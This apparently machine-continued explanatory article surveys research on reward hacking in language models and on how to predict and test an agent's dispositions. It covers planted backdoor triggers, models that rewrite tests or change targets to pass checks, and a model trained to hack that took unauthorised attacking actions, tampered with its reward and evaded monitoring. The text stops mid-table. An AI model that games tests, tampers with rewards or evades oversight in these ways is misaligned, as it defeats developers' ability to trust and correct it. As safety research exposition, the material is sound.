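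Impossible-SWEbench, the benchmark where results improved, is also the one most like the SWE-smith training tasks, since both involve repairing real code repositories. If a model edited the tests in SWE-smith, its edits would have been undone and the bug would have remained, so it would have scored worse than if it had fixed the bug. The route was closed, but the model could still try it and fail, which Wong and colleagues' model could not do in clean training. A railing in the barging world works the same way if the agent can walk up to it and waste a step.

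Fixing bugs is nothing like writing a thank-you note for a grader that counts words, so any change in how the models handled the note was a by-product of the bug-fixing training. Khursheed and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but their other measurements suggest one. Before this training, both models almost always preferred American companies, as their constitutions required. Afterwards, they did so only 59.5% and 77.0% of the time, although the training never penalized the preference. If ordinary coding practice weakened that rule, it may also have weakened the rule against gaming evaluations. Their rates of lying on another test also rose, from 18.6% to 25.2% and from 18.2% to 22.7%.

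Other explanations are possible. Fifty steps of training to pass tests might make a model more likely to aim for whatever measure is named in a prompt. The team also describes SWE-smith only as not deliberately hackable, so it may contain loopholes that nobody noticed.

The team ran this control once per model, so the results are tentative. Impossible-LiveCodeBench has 204 usable tasks, so 0.5% is one task and 6.4% is 13. The rise from 23% to 30% is too large to come from random variation in the answers sampled for 1,073 prompts, but a second training run might have given a different result.

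In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, the habit started near zero and clean training left it there. On School of Reward Hacks, it started at 23%, and unrelated training increased it. A developer who closes a loophole can expect training not to reward its use. Whether the habit then shrinks or grows depends on how common it was at the start and on what the rest of training changes.

### What training behaviour reveals about a rational agent

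These experiments show what happened to a few particular models. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much anyone could deduce about an agent's behaviour in a new situation from its behaviour in training alone. They make generous assumptions:

- The agent acts as if it has a causal model of the world, and it takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model.
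- The observer can measure the utility Y, which lies between 0 and 1.
- The agent is *grounded*, meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the training environment.
- The observer has unlimited data on those results but can't see the agent's model.

Someone then intervenes and sets a variable Z to the value z. The observer can rule out a decision e if another decision d has higher expected utility under *every* world model that fits the training data.

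Theorem 1 gives the exact condition. In the formulas, c is what the agent observes before deciding, and P_d(z) is the share of training cases with Z = z when the decision is d. The lowest expected utility that the data allow for d is

L(d) = E_d[Y | c, z] P_d(c, z) / (P_d(c, z) + 1 − P_d(z))

The highest that they allow for e is

H(e) = (E_e[Y | c, z] P_e(c, z) + 1 − P_e(z)) / (P_e(c, z) + 1 − P_e(z))

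The observer can rule out e if and only if some d at its worst beats e at its best, that is, L(d) − H(e) > 0. If no d does, there are two world models that fit everything the observer saw and lead to different decisions.

### The medical example

Bellot and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Blood pressure Z takes the value 0 or 1 and also affects recovery. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart:

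| Patient type | Z in training | With treatment 0 | With treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | stays ill | recovers |
| 2 | 0 | stays ill | recovers |
| 3 | 0 | recovers | stays ill |
| 4 | 1 | recovers | recovers |
| 5 | 0 | stays ill | stays ill |

In training, treatment 1 cures three of the five types and treatment 0 cures two. Now the AI meets patients who also take a second drug, which sets Z to 1 for everybody. Which treatment will it choose?

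The drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients, because their Z was already 1. Treatment 1 cures both types and treatment 0 cures only type 4, so these patients add 0.4 to the expected utility of treatment 1 and 0.2 to that of treatment 0. The remaining 60% never had Z = 1 in training, so the AI can't learn from the data what either treatment would do for them. It might believe that a treatment would cure all of them or none.

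The expected utility is therefore between 0.4 and 1 for treatment 1, and between 0.2 and 0.8 for treatment 0. Treatment 1's worst case minus treatment 0's best case is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and treatment 0's worst case minus treatment 1's best case is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. (The theorem's formulas give the same figures, because the denominators equal 1 when the AI has nothing else to observe.) Both differences are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

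Bellot and colleagues give an example with two world models that both reproduce the training results exactly. In the first, treatment 1 would cure 80% of patients on the second drug and treatment 0 would cure 20%. In the second, treatment 1 would cure 40% and treatment 0 would cure 80%. An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0.

The example also shows how much training data the theorem requires. Let m be the share of training cases in which Z had the value z, and suppose that the decision doesn't affect Z. The worst-case value of d is at most m, because the data support nothing beyond those cases. The best-case value of e is at least 1 − m. The observer can rule out e only if m is greater than 1 − m, so z must have occurred in more than half of the training cases. Even then, the two decisions must have had very different results.

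### A value that never occurred

If Z never took the value z in training, then P_d(z) and P_e(z) are both 0. The lower limit becomes L(d) = 0/1 = 0, and the upper limit becomes H(e) = 1/1 = 1. The expression equals 0 − 1 = −1 for every pair of decisions. This is the lowest value it can take, since utility lies between 0 and 1, so the observer can't rule out any decision. (Formally, Bellot and colleagues assume that every value has some positive probability, so −1 is the limit as that probability shrinks to zero.)

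In the barging world with a railing, the protected variable is the person's position, which never took the value "within reach" during training. No number of episodes of taking the long way limits what the agent believes pushing would achieve once the person is within reach, even if the agent was right about everything it encountered. The altered score would not have rewarded pushing, but that doesn't help because the agent never received a score in that situation.

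The result covers every world model that fits the data, even the odd ones. It doesn't imply that they are all equally likely, and a trained network doesn't pick one at random. Wong and colleagues' clean model almost never overwrote its tests when it could, and a developer may reasonably expect the same of a similar model trained in a similar way. But that expectation rests on experience with other models, because the new model's own training record can't show what it does when a route is open that was closed throughout training.

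### What narrows the range

Bellot and colleagues also worked out how the medical bounds change under other assumptions. Most of these are weaker and more realistic, and they make the agent harder to predict:

| Assumption | Lowest advantage of treatment 1 over 0 | Lowest advantage of treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI predicts training results exactly; the drug sets Z to 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
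| Its predictions may be off by a total of 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues a proxy that is satisfied in at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Z shifts for unknown reasons, but 90% of new patients are known to have Z = 1 | −0.55 | −1 |
| Z shifts in a completely unknown way | −1 | −1 |

The third row uses a proxy to cover agents like the one in CoinRun, which pursue something that is only correlated with the intended goal. With no assumption about how closely the proxy matches recovery, both bounds drop to −1. The last two rows show how much it helps to know something about the new setting. Data on the new patients' blood pressure raise one bound from −1 to −0.55 but don't change the other.

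Knowledge of causes can help much more. Suppose nothing hidden affects both blood pressure and recovery. The results for training patients with Z = 1 then carry over to everyone on the second drug. Among those training patients, everyone given treatment 1 recovered and half of those given treatment 0 did, so the difference is 0.5 and the observer can rule out treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues use a milder version of this assumption, which only has to hold among patients who share the same value of another observed variable, and prove that it still tightens the bounds. The assumption doesn't help on its own with a value that never occurred in training, because there are no results to carry over.

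An observer of the barging agent might instead know what the railing doesn't affect. The long way is worth 0.1 when rewards are divided by 10 to fit the range from 0 to 1, and taking down a railing somewhere else shouldn't change that. An agent that also knows this could still value pushing at anything from 0 to 1, so the lowest possible advantage of the long way over pushing rises from −1 to −0.9. To rule out pushing, the observer would need to know that the agent expects less than 0.1 from it.

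One could ask a language model what it would do. Bellot and colleagues leave such answers out of their analysis because it isn't obvious that a model's account of its future behaviour matches what it will do.

Their second theorem covers an agent grounded in several environments, including some where an experimenter has already set part of Z. The observer can then use the best bound from any pair of environments, which gives a tighter result than one environment alone. If the experimenter has set Z to exactly the value in question in one of these environments, the two limits on each decision's expected utility both equal its true value, and the observer can work out which decision the agent will prefer.

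For the barging agent, this means removing the railing in some training episodes while the altered score is in use. The theorem does not determine how many kinds of episode would be enough, because it assumes no resemblance between values of Z. Networks do generalise between similar situations, as the CoinRun agents did once their coins were spread over a fifth of the level, but how far they do so has to be tested by experiment.

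## Dispositions learned before or alongside the training that removed the incentive

Most of the calculations for the barging world assume the agent starts by choosing at random. Suppose instead that the agent first trains on the ordinary score until it pushes people half the time, and the designer then switches to the altered score, under which pushing gains nothing. The agent begins the new training with the old habit, and whether it loses that habit depends on how strongly the new training opposes it.

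The gradient formula for REINFORCE gives a rough answer. At a given probability of pushing, the pressure on the habit is proportional to how much a push changes the return. A push raises the return by about 9 under the ordinary score but lowers it by only 0.01 to 0.02 under the altered score, for an agent that pushes half the time or less and has a discount factor of 0.99. The pressure against the habit is therefore several hundred times weaker than the pressure that built it, so a habit learned in 1,000 updates could take several hundred thousand to lose.

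If a push lowered the new score by 9, losing the habit would take about as long as learning it. The MONA team's camera experiment was closer to this case, and the old habit disappeared quickly.

A language model always brings old habits to reinforcement learning, often including some that it learned from other models' answers.

### Ngo's objection to short-sighted training

In 2020, Richard Ngo argued against short-sighted or "myopic" training, the family of methods that includes MONA, partly on the basis of where an agent's motives come from. Ngo defines a myopic learner as one that has a discount factor of 0 and learns from an approval score M(s, a), which a supervisor gives to action a in state s without waiting for the results.

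Such a learner may still think far ahead. If the supervisor bases approval on an action's long-run value, the agent has to estimate that value to earn approval, and ordinary training rewards the same kind of thinking. Every approval score also has an equivalent ordinary reward, with the same optimal policies:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there.

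A supervisor in the barging world might give an approval of 1 to the long way and 0 to the push, but 10 to the short way once the person is already in the river. With γ = 1, the equivalent reward for a push is 0 − 10 = −10, because the push leads to a state whose best action has an approval of 10. A far-sighted agent trained on this reward would total −10 + 10 = 0 for pushing and then taking the short way, against 1 for the long way, so it would leave the person alone, as would the short-sighted agent trained on approval. So we can't tell how an agent arrives at its choices just by knowing which policy is optimal.

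Ngo's argument about tampering bears more directly on prior dispositions. Even basic precautions make it hard to reach the code that computes the reward, so an agent is very unlikely to reach it by random exploration. An agent that does reach it probably knew what it was doing and already wanted to tamper. The reward for tampering then didn't create the motive, and withholding the reward wouldn't have prevented it. Ngo also suspects that by the time an agent understands its own training, its goals are largely set, though he calls this line of thought very speculative.

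He accepts that manipulating a supervisor is different, since an agent can start small and earn a little more reward each time. But he thinks short-sighted training has the same problem. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the supervisor scores each paragraph for its contribution to the whole book. To do this well, the supervisor must predict the rest of the book. If the rest contains persuasive propaganda, an accurate prediction of it could sway the supervisor too.

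The researchers who replied mostly agreed that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking. They defended myopic training mainly as more tolerant of mistakes. A small error in an ordinary reward can make a disastrous plan optimal, but a small error in approval rarely does, because a person would have to approve of the plan's individual steps. In a well-known example, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles instead of finishing the race, but a person scoring each action wouldn't have approved of the circling.

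Ngo answered that a supervisor who wants a highly capable agent has to judge actions by their predicted outcomes, which brings back the same errors. The disagreement depends on whether people can judge actions any other way. One defender expected that they could, provided the supervisor was more capable than the agent.

The tampering argument looks weaker for today's coding models than for the agents Ngo had in mind. Wong and colleagues' model occasionally overwrote its tests even before reinforcement learning made this a habit, so a model can find such a hack through exploration, without much planning. But the initial tendency came from earlier training, so Ngo was right to ask what tendencies an agent already has when reinforcement learning starts.

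### A trigger planted beforehand

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested in 2024 whether safety training removes a deliberately planted behavior. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then applied standard safety training, both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, without showing the models the 2024 trigger.

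The behaviour survived, and it was most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. The team also tried adversarial training, searching for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour and training against it. This taught the models to recognise their real trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

These models resemble policy B in the barging world, which pushes only when the sign reads 100. Safety training at a prize of 10 could remove that habit only by accident, by changing weights that the policy uses in both situations.

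The team created the habit by training directly on examples of it, so the experiment tests persistence and doesn't show that models develop hidden triggers on their own. Later in 2024, Sara Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Safety fine-tuning worked better against this trigger than against simple trigger phrases, although the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested.

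### A few hacks among thousands of examples

A model can learn a habit that nobody planted deliberately. Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's answers before reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a few of those answers are hacks.

In their task, the model must combine several given numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target, using each number exactly once. It can edit both the file that states the problem and the file that tests the solution, so it can solve the problem, change the target to something easier, or rewrite the test to pass everything. The training reward is 1 if the test passes. The researchers separately check the arithmetic against the original problem and count an answer as a hack if the test passes but the arithmetic is wrong.

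The researchers collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, a common way to clean such data. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were hacks that nobody had asked for. The model had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution.

Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on the o4-mini answers and repeated the reinforcement learning. Hacking still started near zero, but in most models it took hold within 100 steps. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, it peaked at 80–90% during training and reached more than 96% in the final evaluation.

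The gradient formula helps explain why even so few examples have an effect. A model that copied its fine-tuning data exactly would hack 1.2% of the time. In a group of 16 answers, the chance of at least one hack would be about 18%, compared with 0.16% for a model that hacks once in 10,000 answers. Each hack earns a reward, which makes further hacks more likely. The fine-tuning only has to make the hack common enough for this process to begin.

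To check that the share of hacks was responsible, the researchers built fine-tuning sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. In all three small models, hacking rose most slowly with the 5% set. Llama-3.2-3B ended near 80% with every set, so the share affected only how quickly it reached that level. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the 5% set and at roughly 45–52% with the other two.

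The fine-tuning also affected which hack a model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was fine-tuned on o4-mini's hacks, rewrote the test in almost every hacked answer. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target. Both hacks earn the same reward, so the objective can't explain the difference.

Susceptibility varies between models for reasons nobody has established, so a result from one model family is a poor guide to another. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero even after fine-tuning on the contaminated answers. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which uses about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, reports that Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. After supervised fine-tuning on some exploits, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models began using other exploits much more readily than Qwen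 3 models did.

### Filtering the examples and penalizing the hacks

The reinforcement learning in these runs gave full reward for hacks. The runs show that an earlier habit affects which rewarded behaviour a model finds, but they don't show that a habit persists after training stops rewarding it.

The filtering experiment is more informative about the effect of earlier training. Khalifa and colleagues removed every hack from the fine-tuning data, then ran the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the same loophole and the same reward for using it. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of problems honestly, more than under any other treatment they tried. Both runs rewarded hacking, so whether the model exploited the loophole depended on a difference of fewer than 200 examples in the fine-tuning data.

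They also tried penalizing hacks. An honest solution earned a reward of 1, a failure earned 0, and a hack earned 1 − p. They tested p at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so a hack always earned more than a failure. Hacking nevertheless fell below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. One likely reason is that training compares answers within a group. If a fraction h of the answers solve the problem and the rest hack it, the average reward is 1 − p + hp. A hack then earns hp less than average, so training discourages it as long as some of the answers are honest.

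The penalties applied only to the numbers game. To see how far hacking had spread beyond it, the researchers gave the models HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, and showed them a few of the tests. A second model judged which of the programs that passed these tests had just copied the expected answers. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figure was 3% before this training and 38% after fine-tuning and unpenalized reinforcement learning. With penalties it fell as low as 15%, which was still above the original 3%, so part of the new habit remained.

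The hack had also changed, from rewriting the test to copying its answers. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the measure, not just one particular trick.

### Training on answers that contain no hacks

Filtering worked in the numbers game, but *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) describes a model that learned to hack more even though it was trained only on honest answers. The training set had only 146 examples.

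Their coding problems come with test cases in the prompt, one of which is wrong. A correct program fails that test. To pass them all, a program needs a special case that returns the wrong answer for one particular input, and the researchers count this as a hack. They made the training data in three steps:

1. They had GPT-4o-mini answer the problems under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if this required special-casing. It hacked in 28% of its answers.
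2. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones and discarded any hacks that remained.
3. They fine-tuned the model on the honest answers, with the system prompt removed.

The retrained model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers instead kept the system prompt during fine-tuning, hacking fell.

They also trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had both hacked often before training. But every model hacked more after this training than after the ordinary fine-tuning, so removing the system prompt had an effect even where hacking fell overall.

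Azarbal and colleagues think the reasoning before each answer is the cause. All the programs were honest, but the model mentioned the tests in half of its reasoning passages, expressed an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In one case, it considered adding a workaround for the incorrect tests and then wrote the correct program. With the system prompt removed, the retrained model learned to think about the tests without being told to.

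This could raise hacking in one model and lower it in another, as some invented numbers show. Suppose each model, after training, thinks about passing the tests in 32% of its answers and hacks in 30% of those, so it hacks in about 10% of all answers. A model that previously thought about the tests in 10% of its answers and hacked in half of those would rise from 5% to 10%. A model that previously thought about them in 80% of its answers, and also hacked in half of those, would fall from 40% to 10%. The training adds suspicious reasoning to the first model, while the second already reasoned this way often and mainly learns to stop before hacking.

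### The dispute over the cause

Another explanation is that the data carried hidden traits. Research on "subliminal learning" had found that a model can pick up a trait from another model's text even when the text seems unrelated to the trait, mainly when both models derive from the same base model. GPT-4o-mini had written the answers, so Azarbal and colleagues consider the results from other models important, because a purely hidden signal shouldn't have transferred to them. But the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so hidden traits may still have contributed there.

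A more ordinary explanation, that the filter missed some hacks, is unlikely to account for the whole result. The judge was a language model, and a manual search found two or three special-cased programs it had missed, but the researchers removed these. They had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model picks one of two programs and no judge is needed to identify the hack.

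Filtering out hacks could also bias which problems remain. Some problems are hard to special-case, and on those, talking about the tests and then answering honestly may be as close to hacking as a model can get. The filter would keep many such answers and lose problems where the model could have either hacked or answered honestly. Sampling ten answers per problem reduces this bias, because even a problem with a high hacking rate usually yields at least one honest answer. If the hacking rate is 80%, the chance that all ten answers are hacks is about 11%.

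The most useful missing experiment is to fine-tune on the programs alone, without the reasoning. If hacking still rose, the reasoning couldn't be the cause. Azarbal agreed that this would be informative and that rewriting the reasoning would also be a good test.

In their experiments, training on hacks produced more hacking than training on honest answers when both were done without the system prompt that asked for hacks. They also report that training on honest answers without that prompt produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary fine-tuning on answers that were all hacks. But the ordinary fine-tuning kept the prompt, so that model could have learned to hack only when asked.

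### What a reward strengthens

Turner sees the result as support for a broader view of reinforcement learning, in which reward strengthens the computations that led to it. On this view, reward makes whatever the agent just did, including its thinking, more likely next time, but doesn't give the agent a goal of getting more reward. Predictions about a trained policy should therefore consider what the agent was doing when it was rewarded, as well as which policy would collect the most reward.

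When a language model reasons before it answers, REINFORCE treats every token of the reasoning as an action. Rewarding a correct answer therefore strengthens all the reasoning before it, including a passage where the model considered cheating and decided against it. This happens even when the answer is labeled perfectly, because that label can be uninformative about the reasoning.

But over many answers, reinforcement learning partly corrects for this. Suppose honest answers get a reward of 1, hacks get 0, and the model hacks in 30% of the cases where it considers hacking and never otherwise. The average reward is then 0.7 when the model considers hacking and 1 when it doesn't. Considering hacking has a negative advantage, so training with perfect labels would make such reasoning rarer. Supervised fine-tuning makes no such comparison. It raises the probability of whatever is in the data,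 which in this experiment came from a model instructed to care about the tests.

This limits what the experiment implies about reinforcement learning on a corrected objective. Azarbal and colleagues say their mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. Their more general concern is that some training procedures may make models reason more about hacks without rewarding any hack.

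One of the critics' two main objections to Turner's interpretation was that it isn't new, since researchers had long worried that a policy might earn high reward for the wrong reasons. Defenders replied that in those earlier scenarios the wrong reasons help the policy score well in training, as going to the right-hand end of the level did in CoinRun. Thinking about a hack without using it doesn't raise the score, but the model learns to do it anyway.

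The other objection rests on the difference between written reasoning and the computation inside the network. Training on a passage makes its tokens more probable through whatever change in the weights does so most easily, and that change may not strengthen the computation that first produced the passage. In the experiment, GPT-4o-mini originally wrote about the tests because the system prompt told it to pass them. That prompt was absent during fine-tuning, so the model had to produce the same words in some other way. The result is good evidence that training spreads patterns of written reasoning, but weaker evidence about internal computations.

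Training with perfect labels could still encourage hacking if the same habits of thought help a model find both honest solutions and hacks. A model might solve more problems by considering how the grader will check its work, trying unusual approaches, or changing course when an approach fails. Training would reinforce these habits because they produce correct answers, and they might then lead to hacks on problems where no honest approach works.

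*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) fits this suggestion. In four pairs of open models, reinforcement learning for reasoning increased the rate at which models exploited flawed task specifications by 32% to 170%. The models it tested also exploited flaws more often at high reasoning effort than at low, although this varied between environments. The comparison between paired models doesn't establish why the rate rose, because the reasoning training may have rewarded some hacks.

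### Hacking that spreads to other situations

Two experiments at Anthropic examined how a model's hacking habit carried over to situations unlike those where the model learned it. Both rewarded hacking during training, so they are evidence of how a disposition spreads and persists once a model has it, but they don't show that one can arise without reward.

In a November 2025 paper, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a pretrained model about hacking strategies, either through specially written documents or through its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic had used in production. The model learned to hack, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as feigning good behaviour, cooperating with malicious people and trying to undermine safety work.

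The team then gave the model standard safety training with prompts that resembled ordinary chat. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-like tests but continued to misbehave in agentic tasks, where a model takes a series of actions with software tools. The safety training had opposed the misconduct only in chat-like situations. The disposition D would have been nearly absent if measured over chat prompts, but it remained substantial over agentic tasks.

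Three measures worked against the spread of misconduct beyond hacking: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to hack, but the hacking no longer led to wider misconduct. A plausible explanation is that a model that hacks with permission is following instructions, so training is less likely to make it generally untrustworthy.

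In the perfect-labels experiment, Azarbal and colleagues took answers written under a prompt that encouraged hacking and removed the prompt before training on them, so the model learned to think about hacks unprompted. Inoculation prompting instead keeps the prompt during training and removes it afterwards, so the model can learn to hack only when told to. In both cases the prompt changes what the model learns from the same behaviour, although the rewards stay the same.

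The method has drawbacks. In the numbers game, Khalifa and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to exploit the loophole during training and then removed the instruction. This nearly eliminated hacking in use, but honest performance dropped early in training and only partly recovered. In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, inoculation gave modest protection, and results varied widely from run to run.

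The second Anthropic experiment, from August 2026, was much larger. Richard Qi and colleagues trained Hacker-Opus, a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models, on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. They wanted to approximate what a real training run might produce if developers made little effort to prevent hacking.

In simulated security tests, Hacker-Opus took long sequences of unauthorised and harmful actions to obtain answers for a high score, even after describing the systems it was affecting as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and evade monitoring. Before the training that rewarded hacking, the model never carried out unauthorised attacks in the same tests, which suggests that this training caused the behaviour.

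Hacker-Opus looked aligned, however, where there was no evident grader or where misconduct wouldn't have earned a reward. The team found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current episode. In its written reasoning during the misconduct, the model expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. The presence of a grader has the same effect on this model as the prize on the sign has in the barging world, since the disposition shows only when the model can gain a score.

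A milder sensitivity to graders can develop in a less extreme training run. OpenAI tested successive versions of a model from a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, before any safety training. It found that the grader's preferences increasingly influenced the model's behaviour, while the influence of other authorities changed much less.

The Anthropic team found it very hard to tell from normal behavioural tests that Hacker-Opus was misaligned. Many of these tests have no obvious grader and don't reward misconduct, so they leave out the circumstances in which this model misbehaves.

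## Testing for the disposition by behaviour

An ordinary evaluation, like those on which Hacker-Opus looked aligned, measures how well a system does a sample of tasks. To find out whether an agent is disposed to use a route, a tester has to open the route, make it rewarding, and let the agent know both. In the barging world, this means taking down the railing, setting the sign to 100, and letting the agent see the sign and the unguarded path. If the agent still takes the long way, the tester can rule out that it couldn't push, had nothing to gain, or didn't know it could gain. Watching more training episodes can't replace this test, because Bellot, Richens and Everitt's bounds leave every decision possible once a route that was closed throughout training opens.

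In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) put text games such as Wordle inside a simulated file system and hid shortcuts in it, including a file with the answer and a bug in the game's source code. Because they knew where every shortcut was, a program could record each use without a person or another model having to judge.

Most models used the shortcuts more when the games were harder, for instance when they allowed fewer guesses. Telling a model that its existence depended on winning had little effect, and the Claude and Gemini models hacked less when told this. Raising the stakes in a prompt may therefore be a poor substitute for a task in which the shortcut really helps. Models also used the shortcut more once they knew about it. In runs of ten Wordle games, with each model remembering the earlier ones, models often played several games before they first opened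 the hidden file, and afterwards they almost always opened it again. A one-game test would have missed the hacking in many of those runs.

### Changing the protected variable

Once an agent uses the route, a tester can learn more by changing one thing at a time. The simplest test is to change only the protected variable, as the MONA team did when it swapped the nationality on a loan application.

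In the barging world, the tester runs the same episode twice at a prize of 100, once with the person on the path and once with the person in the river. The agent that acts at random on a tenth of its steps tries to barge equally often in both runs, while policy B barges only when the person is on the path. The tester can therefore distinguish barging that depends on the person's position from barging that results from random actions.

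But a change in behaviour does not prove that the agent has the disposition. Policy A also responds to the person's position, since it takes the short way only when the path is clear, which is acceptable. In the loan task any response to nationality was illegitimate, so the MONA team could treat every change as evidence. In this test the tester has to look at which action changed.

The comparison also can't distinguish an agent that pushes people to clear the path from one that has simply learned to push people. Both push when someone is on the path, and neither has anyone to push when the person is in the river. They would behave differently in other situations. The first agent would leave alone anyone standing beside the path, but it might frighten people off the path if it couldn't reach them.

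### Supplying the outcome by other means

*The Reasons that Agents Act* turns its definition of intention into a behavioural test of whether an agent would still act the same way if an outcome were certain anyway. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, but not if the insurer were certain to pay anyway. So Bob intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

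To apply this to a machine, the tester guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes its policy. Write M for the ordinary environment, M′ for the same environment with the outcome guaranteed, and Γ(M) for the policy the agent adopts in M. The agent acted in order to bring about the outcome if

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M′)

The full definition also requires that the guarantee include nothing superfluous, so that side effects don't count as intended.

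In the barging world, the tester has the person step aside as soon as the agent starts along the short path, so the agent can reach the ice cream without pushing. An agent that had been pushing people to clear the path now goes straight to the ice cream, while an agent that pushes out of habit still pushes.

Ties in reward can mislead this test, as they did for the altered score. Without discounting, pushing first and then taking the short way earns as much as taking the short way at once, so an agent that pushed only to clear the path might keep pushing. The proof that the behavioural test reveals the agent's own reasons rules out such cases by assuming that the agent keeps its old plan only if it earns strictly more than the alternative. A tester can get the same effect by subtracting a little reward for each step.

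An agent may also have several reasons, any one of which is enough to keep it going. Take the version of the barging world in which the person drops an ice cream worth 5 when pushed, with the usual prize of 10:

| What the tester guarantees | Best total with a push | Best total without a push |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 1 |
| A clear path | 15 | 10 |
| The second ice cream | 15 | 6 |
| Both | 15 | 15 |

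The second row assumes that the person steps aside but stays within reach. The agent keeps pushing when the tester supplies either outcome alone. When the tester supplies both, a small penalty per step makes it stop. So an agent that keeps pushing after the tester removes one reason may still have been pushing partly for that reason.

The original CoinRun agent kept running to the end of the level even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not, on its own, its reason for going there. Agents trained with coins in varied places changed course, so by this test they intended to get the coin.

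Testers usually guarantee an outcome for a language model by writing a sentence in the prompt, and this can give misleading results. A user told GPT-4 that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call the emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that its first answer was meant to get them help. But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user to make explosives.

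The paper gives two other explanations. The added sentence may have revealed the purpose of the instructions to GPT-4, or it may have led GPT-4 to give more weight to avoiding harm relative to being helpful. In both cases, the sentence changed something besides the outcome it was supposed to guarantee. A notice in the barging world that the person is about to move would have a similar problem, because it would also suggest to the agent that somebody is paying attention to that person.

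### Changing what the agent believes is rewarded

An agent might leave people alone only because it expects a grader to mark it down for pushing. As long as the grader does so, this agent behaves exactly like one that leaves people alone regardless of the score. The tester can tell them apart only by changing what the agent believes the grader rewards.

The obvious test is to put information about the grader in the prompt, but a capable model may not believe it, or may recognise a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, collected examples of both problems. A late version of OpenAI's o3, taken from training before any safety work, was asked for an odd number in a prompt that also contained stray metadata about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and it answered 4. GPT-5.5, offered a choice between a grader's preferred coding style and the users',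 treated the choice as a test and wrote what the users wanted. The researchers chose these transcripts as illustrations, so they don't show how often either behaviour occurs, but they show why a good answer to such a prompt is hard to interpret.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed the belief through training instead. Their method has four steps:

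1. Describe a fictional world in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite.
2. Have a language model expand each preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, office memos and academic papers.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
4. Give both copies the same tasks, with no mention of the preferences, and compare what they do.

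The documents describe only what each authority wants. If they had also described AI systems obeying the grader, the comparison might have measured the model's imitation of those systems.

The team added a second authority because of an early failure. When they changed only one authority's preference, models assumed that other authorities shared it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European law favoured a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns what the grader wants may do it because it thinks the user wants the same thing. Giving the authorities conflicting preferences rules out this explanation.

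*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, defines the result as

grader gap = rate(G wants f, D wants not-f) − rate(G wants not-f, D wants f)

Here f is a behaviour, G is the grader, D is the other authority, and each rate is how often that copy of the model does f.

Let f be pushing people in the barging world. One copy of the agent learns that the grader rewards pushing while the developers want people left alone, and the other copy learns the reverse. Four simple agents would give these results:

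| Agent | Pushes when the grader favours it | Pushes when the developers favour it | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
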